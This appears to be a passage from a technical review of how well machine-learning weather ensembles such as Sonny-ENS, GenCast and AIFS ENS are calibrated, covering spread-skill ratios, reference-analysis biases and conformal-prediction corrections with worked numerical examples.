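Sonny-ENS uses dropout, one of the simplest sources of randomness. The network first trains on single forecasts, then on the fair CRPS with two members that differ only in which units are switched off. Finally, three copies train on rollouts of one to three days. Each copy supplies 17 members, all starting from the same ERA5 state and using new dropout patterns at every 12-hour step. In *WeatherBench Probability*, a network that relied on dropout alone had far too little spread. The training loss is probably the main reason for the difference, though the networks also differ in size and design.

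In 2020, the average ratio across geopotential, temperature, humidity and two wind components at selected heights stayed between 0.987 and 0.996 at every lead time. Its average distance from 1 was 0.007, the smallest of any ensemble Cheon compared. Over a wider set of seven variables and lead times of one to ten days, the ratio averaged 0.99 in both 2020 and 2022.

An average over variables can hide faults that cancel, as can an average over days. For example, the end-to-end ensemble's average of 1.03 at day 1 combines 0.91 for temperature near the ground with 1.10 for sea-level pressure. Sonny-ENS is well calibrated, but other systems are more accurate. GenCast's CRPS was 2.8% lower than Sonny-ENS's in 2020 when GenCast started from ERA5, and FGN's was 6.3% lower in 2022.

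Cheon also removed parts of the design one at a time and measured the effect on 2019 forecasts:

| Change | Increase in CRPS |
|---|---|
| Smaller network (21 million parameters) | 5.2% |
| No training on rollouts | 2.8% |
| One network instead of three | 0.8% |
| Less weight on near-surface wind during rollout training | 0.6% |
| Sea-surface temperature held fixed instead of following the season | 0.2% |

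These tests explain the accuracy better than they explain the calibration, because the CRPS depends only weakly on the spread. They therefore don't show whether using one network instead of three changed the spread noticeably.

The hint is stronger for rollout training. Without it, the forecasts drifted in the tropics, and by day 15 the ensemble-mean error for 500 hPa geopotential there was 146% higher. If the spread stayed the same, a spread-to-error ratio of 1 in the tropics would fall to 0.41. The drop in a global average would be smaller, because geopotential varies much less in the tropics than elsewhere.

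### Where the spread enters and where it grows

To find out how random dropout produces an organised spread, Cheon used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the emulator's internal signals as combinations of a few features. It used at most 32 of its 2,048 features for any patch of the globe and reproduced 64% of the variance in the signals of the emulator's last block. Cheon then ran eight members of one network from 121 start dates in 2019. The variation in the features after the first 12-hour step shows where dropout introduces differences, and the change in spread from 12 hours to three days shows where they grow.

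Dropout introduced 3.8 times as much variance within 20 degrees of the equator as at latitudes above 45 degrees. But the spread in 500 hPa geopotential then grew 1.5-fold at the equator, 2.6-fold near 30°N, and 4.2-fold near 50°N, along the storm tracks.

The growth closely followed the Eady growth rate, a standard measure of how quickly mid-latitude weather systems can develop:

$$\sigma=0.31\,\frac{f}{N}\left|\frac{\partial \mathbf u}{\partial z}\right|$$

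Here *f* measures the effect of the Earth's rotation (zero at the equator), *N* measures how strongly the air resists vertical movement, and the last factor is the change of wind with height. The map of spread growth correlated at 0.91 with the map of this rate and at −0.81 with the map of where dropout introduced the differences.

Unlike a global spread-skill ratio, the maps show that the network amplifies differences in the same regions as the real atmosphere, although the training doesn't specify this pattern directly.

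The maps compare spread with instability, not with error. For temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, the correlation was 0.79. A network that amplified differences in the right places but at half the correct rate would produce the same correlation. Much of the correlation also comes from the contrast between the tropics and the middle latitudes, which any realistic weather model should reproduce.

The maps are also averages over many dates, so they show where spread usually grows, not when. Cheon tested whether the timing could be predicted too, by predicting how far the three-day spread at each place would depart from its local average. For 500 hPa geopotential, the spread at 12 hours explained 1.2% of this variation. Adding the Eady growth rate raised the figure to 1.6%, and adding 100 features from the autoencoder raised it to 4.6%. Spread estimated from eight members is noisy, which lowers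 all three figures, but the measure that maps average growth so well predicts very little of the variation from day to day. Sorting forecasts within the storm tracks by predicted spread, and measuring the error in each group, would test directly whether the ensemble gives useful warnings there.

### An ensemble that starts from observations

The end-to-end ensemble of Almeida and colleagues builds its own starting state from satellite, station, ship and balloon measurements. Its seven estimates of that state are much too close together, with a spread that ranges from 0.43 times the error for 500 hPa geopotential to 0.68 times for the north-south wind near the ground. A day later, after dropout has produced seven different forecasts from each estimate, the average ratio of spread to error is close to 1. It then falls slowly to 0.95 by day 5 and 0.93 by day 10.

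Almeida and colleagues first trained the parts separately and then together. Joint training lowered the day-1 ratio from 1.22 to 1.03, but also lowered the ratio at the start from 0.76 to 0.60. In another version, they trained the forecasting part on unperturbed starting states, so that its dropout couldn't learn to compensate for errors in those states. The encoder's share of the variance at day 1 then rose from 14% to 25%. This supports the suspicion that dropout compensates for missing starting-state uncertainty, at least in the first three days.

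In one experiment, the researchers withheld data from the satellite instrument that most influences the starting state and reran the ensemble on 24 dates. The variance from the encoder rose by 66% to 84% over the first four days, as it should when the system has less data. But the encoder contributes so little of the total variance that the total changed by no more than 4%. If losing the instrument made the forecasts noticeably worse, a user could not have told from the total spread.

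On the grid, the rank histograms are close to flat. With 49 members, the truth should fall outside the ensemble in 4% of cases. It fell outside in 3.1% to 5.5% of cases at day 1, depending on the variable, and in 4.6% to 5.2% at day 10. For 500 hPa geopotential at day 1, the truth was above every member in 3.6% of cases and below every member in 1.7%, so the forecasts were slightly too low.

A version trained to forecast at weather stations did slightly worse. Its ratios were 0.84 to 0.93 for temperature and 0.80 to 0.97 for wind speed, though a supplementary comparison in the same paper gives 0.74 to 0.90 for wind. Station temperatures fell outside the ensemble in 6% to 8% of cases. At day 1, the wind was below every member 6.6% of the time instead of 2%.

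Some of this may not be missing spread. A thermometer measures the air at one point and has its own error, and the system's last step, which converts the gridded forecast to station values, adds no randomness to represent either. An independent error that added 19% to the squared forecast error would lower a ratio from 0.96 to 0.88.

### What a test against the training reanalysis leaves out

Most of these ratios measure error against ERA5, which the emulators also trained on. Testing on a held-back year rules out memorisation, but that year comes from the same reanalysis and has the same kinds of error. If ERA5 is too warm over a region with few observations, an emulator can learn the bias, repeat it in every member and still have a perfect ratio.

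Random errors in the reanalysis can push the ratio either way. Let *E* be the typical error of the ensemble mean relative to the real atmosphere, *A* the typical error of the reanalysis, and ρ the correlation between the two errors. The evaluator measures

$$\text{measured error}^2=E^2+A^2-2\rho EA$$

Suppose the forecast's true error *E* is 1, the analysis error *A* is 0.8, and the ensemble's spread equals *E*, as it should. If the two errors are independent, the measured error is 1.28 and the ratio of spread to measured error is 0.78. If their correlation is 0.7, the measured error is only 0.72 and the ratio is 1.39. The correlation is likely to be high early in a forecast that starts from the reanalysis itself. An ensemble that accurately represents its starting uncertainty will then appear to have too much spread, and one with a ratio of 1 will actually have too little. Price and colleagues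 acknowledge that comparing forecasts with a single analysis favours too little spread at short lead times. At the very start, an ensemble whose members were all identical to the analysis would score best.

Training on ERA5 encourages the same fault, because the CRPS rewards a spread that matches the distance from ERA5. A ratio close to 1 at short lead times therefore partly reflects successful training and is not independent evidence about the atmosphere. The problem fades at longer lead times, when the forecast error is much larger than the reanalysis error and less closely related to it.

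Live forecasts can't start from ERA5, which can make their errors larger. In Cheon's scores for GenCast in 2020, the error in near-ground temperature after one day was 0.49 K when the forecast started from ERA5 and 0.84 K for the operational version, which starts from ECMWF's real-time analysis. If the spread matched the smaller error and didn't change, the ratio of spread to error would drop from 1 to 0.58. Part of the extra error is only a difference between the starting temperatures in ECMWF's analysis and ERA5. The ratio would drop to 0.84 for 500 hPa geopotential, where the two errors differ less.

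Sonny-ENS would probably lose some of its calibration too. When Cheon started a smaller version from the real-time analysis, its CRPS at day 1 rose by 9% to 14%. The ensemble doesn't account for a worse starting state, so its spread should stay about the same. If the errors are normally distributed, an increase of that size would lower a spread-to-error ratio of 0.99 to between 0.87 and 0.91. At day 10 the CRPS rose by less than 1.5%, so the ratio would hardly change.

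The choice of reference can change even the physics-based ensemble's results. Almeida and colleagues found that its spread-to-error ratios against ERA5 and against ECMWF's own analysis differed most at short lead times. For near-surface temperature, they report a ratio of 1.97 at day 1 against ERA5. This is surprising, because disagreement between the two analyses should increase the error and lower the ratio. The figure needs checking before anyone uses it as evidence of excess spread.

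In Polichtchouk and colleagues' tests, combining the emulator with the physics-based ensemble improved near-surface scores by up to 15% when measured against ECMWF's analysis, but typically by only 1% to 3% against weather stations. For wind aloft, they compared spread with error only against the analysis. Repeating that comparison with weather balloon data, after allowing for measurement error, would show how much of AIFS ENS's early excess is real.

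## Audits of interval coverage and corrections applied after training

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) counted how often the truth fell inside the forecast interval, whereas most tests in the previous section compared spread with error. By this measure, three leading weather ensembles were mostly overconfident. The paper then corrected their intervals without retraining the models.

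### Three weather ensembles, 2022 to 2024

The audit scored forecasts of near-surface temperature and 12-hour precipitation from GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM. The reference was ERA5, except for NeuralGCM's precipitation, which the researchers compared with satellite estimates. The last column of the table gives the coverage a perfect ensemble of the same size would achieve, as calculated below.

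| Model | Members | Start dates | Grid | Perfect ensemble, nominal 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 56 (52 in 2024) | Daily | 1° | 87% |
| NeuralGCM | 51 | Every three days | 2.8° | 87% |
| AIFS ENS | 25 | Twice a week | 1° | 83% |

At a lead time of five days, the 90% intervals mostly contained the truth less than 90% of the time. Coverage was especially far from 90% for GenCast's temperatures over the Andes and India, AIFS ENS's temperatures over central Africa, and NeuralGCM's precipitation over the Sahara. GenCast's temperature coverage was better over the ocean than over land, while NeuralGCM's was better over land and AIFS ENS's was similar over both.

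Part of the shortfall comes from the number of members. Asch and colleagues estimated the ends of each interval by interpolating linearly between members. If they used NumPy's default rule, the coverage formula from the section on rank histograms gives the values in the table. AIFS ENS would then fall 7 percentage points short of 90% even with perfect forecasts, and the other two about 3 points short. Placing the quantile at level *p* at position (*n* + 1)*p* in the sorted ensemble would remove nearly all of this part of the shortfall. But the number of members affects every grid point about equally, so it can't explain the regional differences in temperature coverage.

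For precipitation, 90% is often the wrong coverage target for a 90% interval, because many values are exactly zero. If the chance of a dry half-day is 30%, the 5% quantile of a perfect forecast is zero, and the true value can't fall below it. Only the 5% of outcomes above the upper limit are misses, so the interval covers 95%. A perfect forecast's 50% interval would cover 75%. This may be why NeuralGCM's precipitation intervals covered too much at levels below 90%. Coverage is higher still where it almost never rains. Over Antarctica, both of NeuralGCM's interval limits and the true value were often zero, so only empty intervals could have lowered coverage.

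Using ERA5 as the reference could also account for some of the regional faults. ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS ENS on its own operational analyses, so a persistent difference between those analyses and ERA5 would look like a forecast bias. But the fine-tuning data included 2022 and 2023, which could have made the results look better than they should. The maps for AIFS ENS are also noisier than GenCast's. Two forecasts a week give about 310 cases at each grid point, so even if the cases were independent, a coverage of 90% would have a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

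### Why coverage falls on extreme days

Asch and colleagues also calculated coverage only for days when the true value exceeded the 95th percentile for that place and date. Coverage was lower for every model and both variables. They concluded that the models misrepresent the likelihood of extremes.

A perfect forecast would also have lower coverage on these days. For example, a forecast that always gives the normal range for the time of year has a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile of past weather. This interval contains the truth on 90% of all days, but never on days above the 95th percentile.

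Forecasts with more skill suffer less. The table gives the calculated coverage for normally distributed weather and a perfect ensemble with unlimited members.

| Share of the weather's variance that is predictable | All days | Days with an extreme outcome | Days with an extreme forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | — |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 78% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 87% | 90% |

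Selecting days by outcome picks out those when the forecast was too low, as with Gallant and Wilson's river forecasts. Selecting days when the ensemble mean was extreme avoids this.

Selecting by outcome can also favour the worse of two forecasts. In the row with 50% predictable variance, shifting every interval up by half the standard deviation of the weather raises coverage on extreme days from 60% to 88% but lowers coverage on all days from 90% to 82%. Lerch and colleagues, in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), warned that evaluating only extreme observations can discredit even the most skilful forecast. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that this practice rewards forecasters for exaggerating the chance of extremes.

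The audit's result for extremes is therefore not evidence of a fault by itself. GenCast and the others may well be faulty, but showing this requires comparing their coverage with that of a perfect ensemble of equal skill. An evaluator could get this benchmark by treating one member as the truth, selecting the days when that member was extreme, and measuring how often the other members' interval contained it. Measuring coverage on days with an extreme forecast would also help, though it would miss extremes that the ensemble never predicted. For those, the evaluator can check how often values exceeded the threshold when the ensemble gave a probability of, say, 2% that they would.

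### Rescaling the spread

The simplest correction multiplies every member's distance from the ensemble mean by a constant:

$$x_m'=\bar x+\lambda\,(x_m-\bar x)$$

The developer chooses λ from past forecasts that the network wasn't trained on. If the spread was 0.8 times the error, λ is 1.25. The ensemble mean doesn't change, and if λ is the same everywhere, each member keeps its spatial pattern. But a single factor can't correct an ensemble that has too much spread in some places and too little in others.

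Dirkson and Buehner warn that inflating spread that looks too small can also be the wrong correction, making a forecast worse while improving its test results. Their example is the ensemble, described in the section on comparing spread with error, whose members vary twice as much as the truth. Adding noise until its spread matches its error also flattens the rank histogram. The table compares this with the right correction, which is to halve each member's departure from normal. The values are calculated for a very large ensemble and a truth with a variance of 1.

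| Version | Spread-skill ratio | Variance of a member | Average forecast probability of a 1-in-20 extreme | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 4.0 | 21% | 0.59 |
| Noise added | 1.00 | 4.6 | 22% | 0.56 |
| Departures halved | 1.00 | 1.0 | 5% | 0.18 |

Adding noise makes the ensemble pass both tests, but it exaggerates the chance of extremes even more than before. The noise improves the CRPS by about 4%, but this misses nearly all of the available gain. Dirkson and Buehner instead use two factors, one to scale the ensemble mean's departure from normal and one to scale the members' distances from the mean. Both factors are 0.5 in this example.

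### Fitting a distribution to the mean and variance

Ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS, replaces the members with a fitted distribution. For temperature, Asch and colleagues used a normal distribution,

$$\mathcal N\big(a+b\,\bar x,\;\;c+d\,s^2\big)$$

where *x̄* is the ensemble mean and *s*² the ensemble variance. The coefficients *a* and *b* correct the mean. The coefficient *c* adds a constant amount of uncertainty, and *d* controls how much the predicted uncertainty follows the spread. If the spread contained no information about the error, *d* would be close to zero.

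Suppose past forecasts give *a* = −0.5, *b* = 1, *c* = 0.4 and *d* = 1.5. An ensemble with a mean of 20 °C and a variance of 1 then becomes a normal distribution with a mean of 19.5 °C and a variance of 1.9. Its 90% interval runs from 17.2 to 21.8 °C.

The correction for precipitation uses a skewed distribution with a separate probability of no rain. The distribution's centre depends on the ensemble mean and the fraction of dry members, and its width depends on the average difference between members. All the coefficients are fitted at each grid point by minimising the CRPS over the last 30 days of observations.

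EMOS generally improved coverage, but less than the conformal method described below. The comparison probably understates how much EMOS can improve coverage. If the 30 days are calendar days, they contain only about nine AIFS ENS forecasts for estimating four coefficients, although the precipitation fit also used neighbouring grid points. The conformal method used a whole year of past errors. Asch and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search for the EMOS settings might make it a stronger baseline.

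### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. It measures how large they were on a separate calibration set and widens or narrows the intervals to match. Greenbury and colleagues applied the split version to their 100-frame rollouts, separately for each frame, grid cell and variable:

1. Run the trained emulator on *n* simulations that it has never seen.
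2. For each one, divide the error of the ensemble mean by the ensemble spread. This is the score.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 100 simulations, this is the 91st smallest. Call it *q*.
4. For a new simulation, use the interval from *q* spreads below the ensemble mean to *q* spreads above it.

If the new simulation comes from the same settings as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible ranks. The chance that it is no larger than the 91st calibration score is therefore 91/101, or 90.1%, however inaccurate the emulator is. The same argument explains why a perfect ensemble's rank histogram is flat, except that here the exchangeable units are whole simulations.

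Before this correction, the nominal 90% intervals of the CRPS and flow-matching ensembles covered, on average, between 34% and 87% of true values across all four systems. After it, they covered between 90% and 92% on the vortex, smoke and superfluid, and coverage there stayed within 6 points of the target at every frame. The Winkler score, which penalises both width and misses, improved in every case except the CRPS ensemble on the vortex, where it didn't change.

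The intervals had to become much wider. The table gives the median ratio of corrected to original width.

| System | CRPS ensemble | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| Vortex | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Smoke | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Superfluid | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Chemicals | 18 | 8.4 |

Some of this widening makes up for the ensembles having only ten members. With normal errors, a perfect ten-member ensemble would need intervals about 1.4 times as wide as those from the usual interpolation rule. The remaining factor is about 2 for the CRPS ensemble on the smoke and more than 12 on the chemicals. On the chemicals and the superfluid, the corrected interval was wider than the whole range of the true field at 2% to 8% of grid points, so it gave no useful information there.

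### How many simulations calibration needs

Greenbury and colleagues ran 150 new simulations for each system, using about 100 for calibration and the rest for testing. To find how many calibration simulations they needed, they drew random subsets of 9 to 100, 20 for each size. Average coverage stayed between 87% and 96%. With nine simulations, the smallest number that works for a 90% interval, the threshold is the largest score.

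Having few calibration simulations mainly made the intervals too wide. With the smallest subsets, the Winkler score was up to twice as high as with 100 simulations on the three easier systems, and 8 to 24 times as high on the chemicals. With 50 simulations, the scores on those three systems were within 4% of their values with 100. The scores on the chemicals were still 13% to 19% above their values with 100 when 75 were used, so even 100 may be too few for the chemicals.

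Average coverage also does not show variation between grid cells. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage from any one set can be higher or lower at a given cell. The calculated standard deviation of this coverage is 9 percentage points with nine calibration simulations and 3 percentage points with 100.

The smoke emulator was trained on only 200 simulations, so the 100 needed for calibration raise the total by half. A fair comparison would also train an uncorrected emulator on all 300, since more training data might reduce both its errors and its overconfidence.

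### Emulators used outside their training data

In *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024; journal version 2026), Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a range of emulators of differential equations, some of which gave single predictions and others distributions. They report guaranteed coverage across space and time for all of them, including on cases outside the training data. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) gives the method a more general mathematical basis, using the ratio of actual to estimated error as the score. Its experiments on flow through a porous material and on a two-dimensional fluid supported the guarantee.

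The coverage guarantee can extend to cases unlike the training data, but only if the calibration cases resemble them. For example, someone who wants to run the smoke emulator at a buoyancy of 1.0, outside its training range of 0.2 to 0.8, can simulate a few dozen cases at 1.0 and calibrate on those. The intervals will then have the right coverage, though they may be very wide. If all the calibration cases have buoyancies below 0.8, there is no guarantee at 1.0.

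When most of the sensors were removed in the BridgeSRDA test, the error grew much faster than the spread. As a result, a factor calibrated with all the sensors in place would have given intervals about ten times too narrow.

### Updating the correction as forecasts arrive

Weather forecasting systems change, and so do the seasons, so last year's errors may not resemble next year's. The online version of conformal prediction adjusts the interval after every outcome. In its simplest form, it adds padding *c* to both ends of the ensemble's own interval. For a five-day forecast and an allowed miss rate α, the rule is

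$$c_{t+5}=c_{t+4}+\eta\,(\text{err}_t-\alpha)$$

where err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the forecast issued on day *t* missed and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the steps. The five-day delay is there because nobody knows whether a forecast missed until its target date arrives.

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.5 °C, each miss adds 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 °C of padding, and each hit removes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 °C. One miss and nine hits therefore leave the padding unchanged, while two misses and eight hits add a net 0.5 °C. The padding keeps growing while more than 10% of intervals miss, and it shrinks, even below zero, while fewer do.

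Adding up the steps over *T* forecasts gives the guarantee:

$$\text{miss rate}=\alpha+\frac{\text{total change in padding}}{\eta\,T}$$

If temperatures are bounded, so is the padding, and the last term shrinks towards zero however the weather or the model changes, though this can be slow. If all forecasts and outcomes lie within a 40-degree range, the proof guarantees only that the miss rate is within 8.5 percentage points of 10% after 1,000 daily forecasts.

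Asch and colleagues found that coverage converged much faster in practice, coming within 1 percentage point of the target within days and within 0.1 points after about a month. Their experiments used a variant that stores the past year's misses and near misses and adjusts which quantile of them to use as padding. Its step size has no units, so the same value works in both the tropics and the poles.

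The global average coverage of the corrected intervals matched the target almost exactly at every nominal level and at lead times from 1 to 15 days. The spread-skill ratio generally moved closer to 1. The CRPS hardly changed, which rules out intervals that are far too wide but not ones that are moderately too wide. Coverage on extreme days improved for temperature but only marginally for precipitation. Even a perfect forecast would have had coverage below 90% on those days, so the remaining gap doesn't show that the correction failed.

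Padding both ends of an interval equally is an inefficient way to compensate for bias. Suppose an ensemble has the right spread, 1 °C, but is 0.75 °C too cold. Its 90% interval covers 81% of outcomes, and nearly all the outcomes it misses are too warm for it. Equal padding restores 90% coverage by making the interval 25% wider, while removing the bias would restore it without widening the interval. Asch and colleagues suggest correcting the two ends separately as a next step.

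### Right on average, wrong on the day

The online guarantee does not apply to individual forecasts. A method would have 90% coverage even if its intervals included every possible temperature on nine days out of ten and were empty on the tenth.

Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, measured how much real coverage varies from day to day. The study put intervals around single temperature forecasts on a coarse global grid of 2,048 cells. It calibrated the intervals on errors from 2017 and 2018 and tested them on 1,086 forecasts from 2019 to 2021. The table gives the results for a small neural network, with split conformal prediction applied to each cell separately.

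| Lead time | Average coverage | Days with less than 88% of the globe covered | Chance of a miss after a miss the day before | Same chance with the days shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 89.7% | 13% | 20% | 11% |
| 5 days | 89.3% | 23% | 39% | 11% |
| 10 days | 89.3% | 27% | 44% | 11% |

At these lead times, the day-to-day variance in the fraction of the globe covered was 4 to 6 times what it would be if the cells were independent. All eight methods in the study, including two online ones, had this problem, and so did intervals around ECMWF's much more accurate physics-based forecast.

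Some of this would occur even with perfect intervals, because neighbouring cells share the same weather and many would be missed together. Bröcker's result on serial dependence shows that misses can also cluster in time at five and ten days even if the forecasts are reliable, but not at one day. So the rise from 11% to 20% at one day is the clearest sign in the table that the intervals were too narrow in some periods and too wide in others.

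To find the cause, Mariya divided each day's errors by their global average, which requires knowing the outcome. This removed 81% to 92% of the network's excess variation, so most of that variation came from days when errors were large almost everywhere. Predicting those days was much harder. A model based on the season and recent errors improved the interval score by at most 0.6%. Calibrating each season separately improved it by 4% to 6%.

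The intervals in this test had the same width every day, apart from seasonal and online adjustments. An ensemble could do better, because its spread can indicate that a day is hard to predict. Asch and colleagues corrected ensemble intervals, which widen when the members disagree, but they reported coverage averaged over dates, so their results don't show whether coverage was also steadier from day to day.

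The benefit of conformal prediction over simpler methods can also be small. In Mariya's tests, a normal distribution with each cell's past root-mean-square error as its standard deviation had almost the same coverage as conformal prediction, and its interval score differed by less than 0.01 °C. The online methods helped most with ECMWF's forecasts at short lead times. ECMWF upgraded its model several times during the test, and the coverage of a fixed correction at six hours fell from 88.6% in 2019 to 86.4% in 2021. The faster of the two online methods improved the interval score there by about 7%.

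Emulators of simulated systems have the same weakness. In Greenbury and colleagues' chemical simulations, the corrected CRPS intervals covered 92% of the values in 48 held-out simulations, but only 69% for the pattern that forms mazes and 100% for the pattern that forms gliders. Calibrating each pattern separately would address this, but each had only 17 calibration simulations, so the threshold would have been the largest of 17 scores.

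### From intervals back to whole fields

Each conformal interval also covers only one number. If every cell has a 90% interval, the chance that the whole field lies inside its intervals can be close to zero. One way to cover the whole field is to use the largest score in each calibration simulation instead of a separate score for each cell. The resulting band is wider, but it contains the entire field in 90% of cases. For a perfect ensemble with 4,096 independent, normally distributed cells, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 4.2 times the ensemble spread. Real cells are correlated, so the increase would be smaller.

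Even a band for the whole field doesn't provide ensemble members. A hydrologist estimating the total rain over a river basin needs plausible rainfall maps to run through a river model. They can't simply add up the upper limits for each cell, because the cells won't all reach them at once. Asch and colleagues note that correcting each location, variable and lead time separately breaks the links between them.

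Forecasters can partly restore those links with ensemble copula coupling, which assigns the corrected values to the members according to their original ranking. Suppose three members forecast 14, 10 and 12 °C in one town and 7, 3 and 5 °C in another, and the corrected distributions give 9, 12 and 15 °C for the first town and 2, 5 and 8 °C for the second. The first member was the warmest in both towns, so it receives 15 and 8 °C. The second receives 9 and 2 °C, and the third 12 and 5 °C. A related method, the Schaake shuffle, takes the ranking from past observations instead.

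The new members have corrected values in each town and the original ensemble's pattern across towns. If that pattern was wrong, the total over a region will still have the wrong spread, and the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to that total. The total would need to be calibrated separately, using past forecasts of the total.
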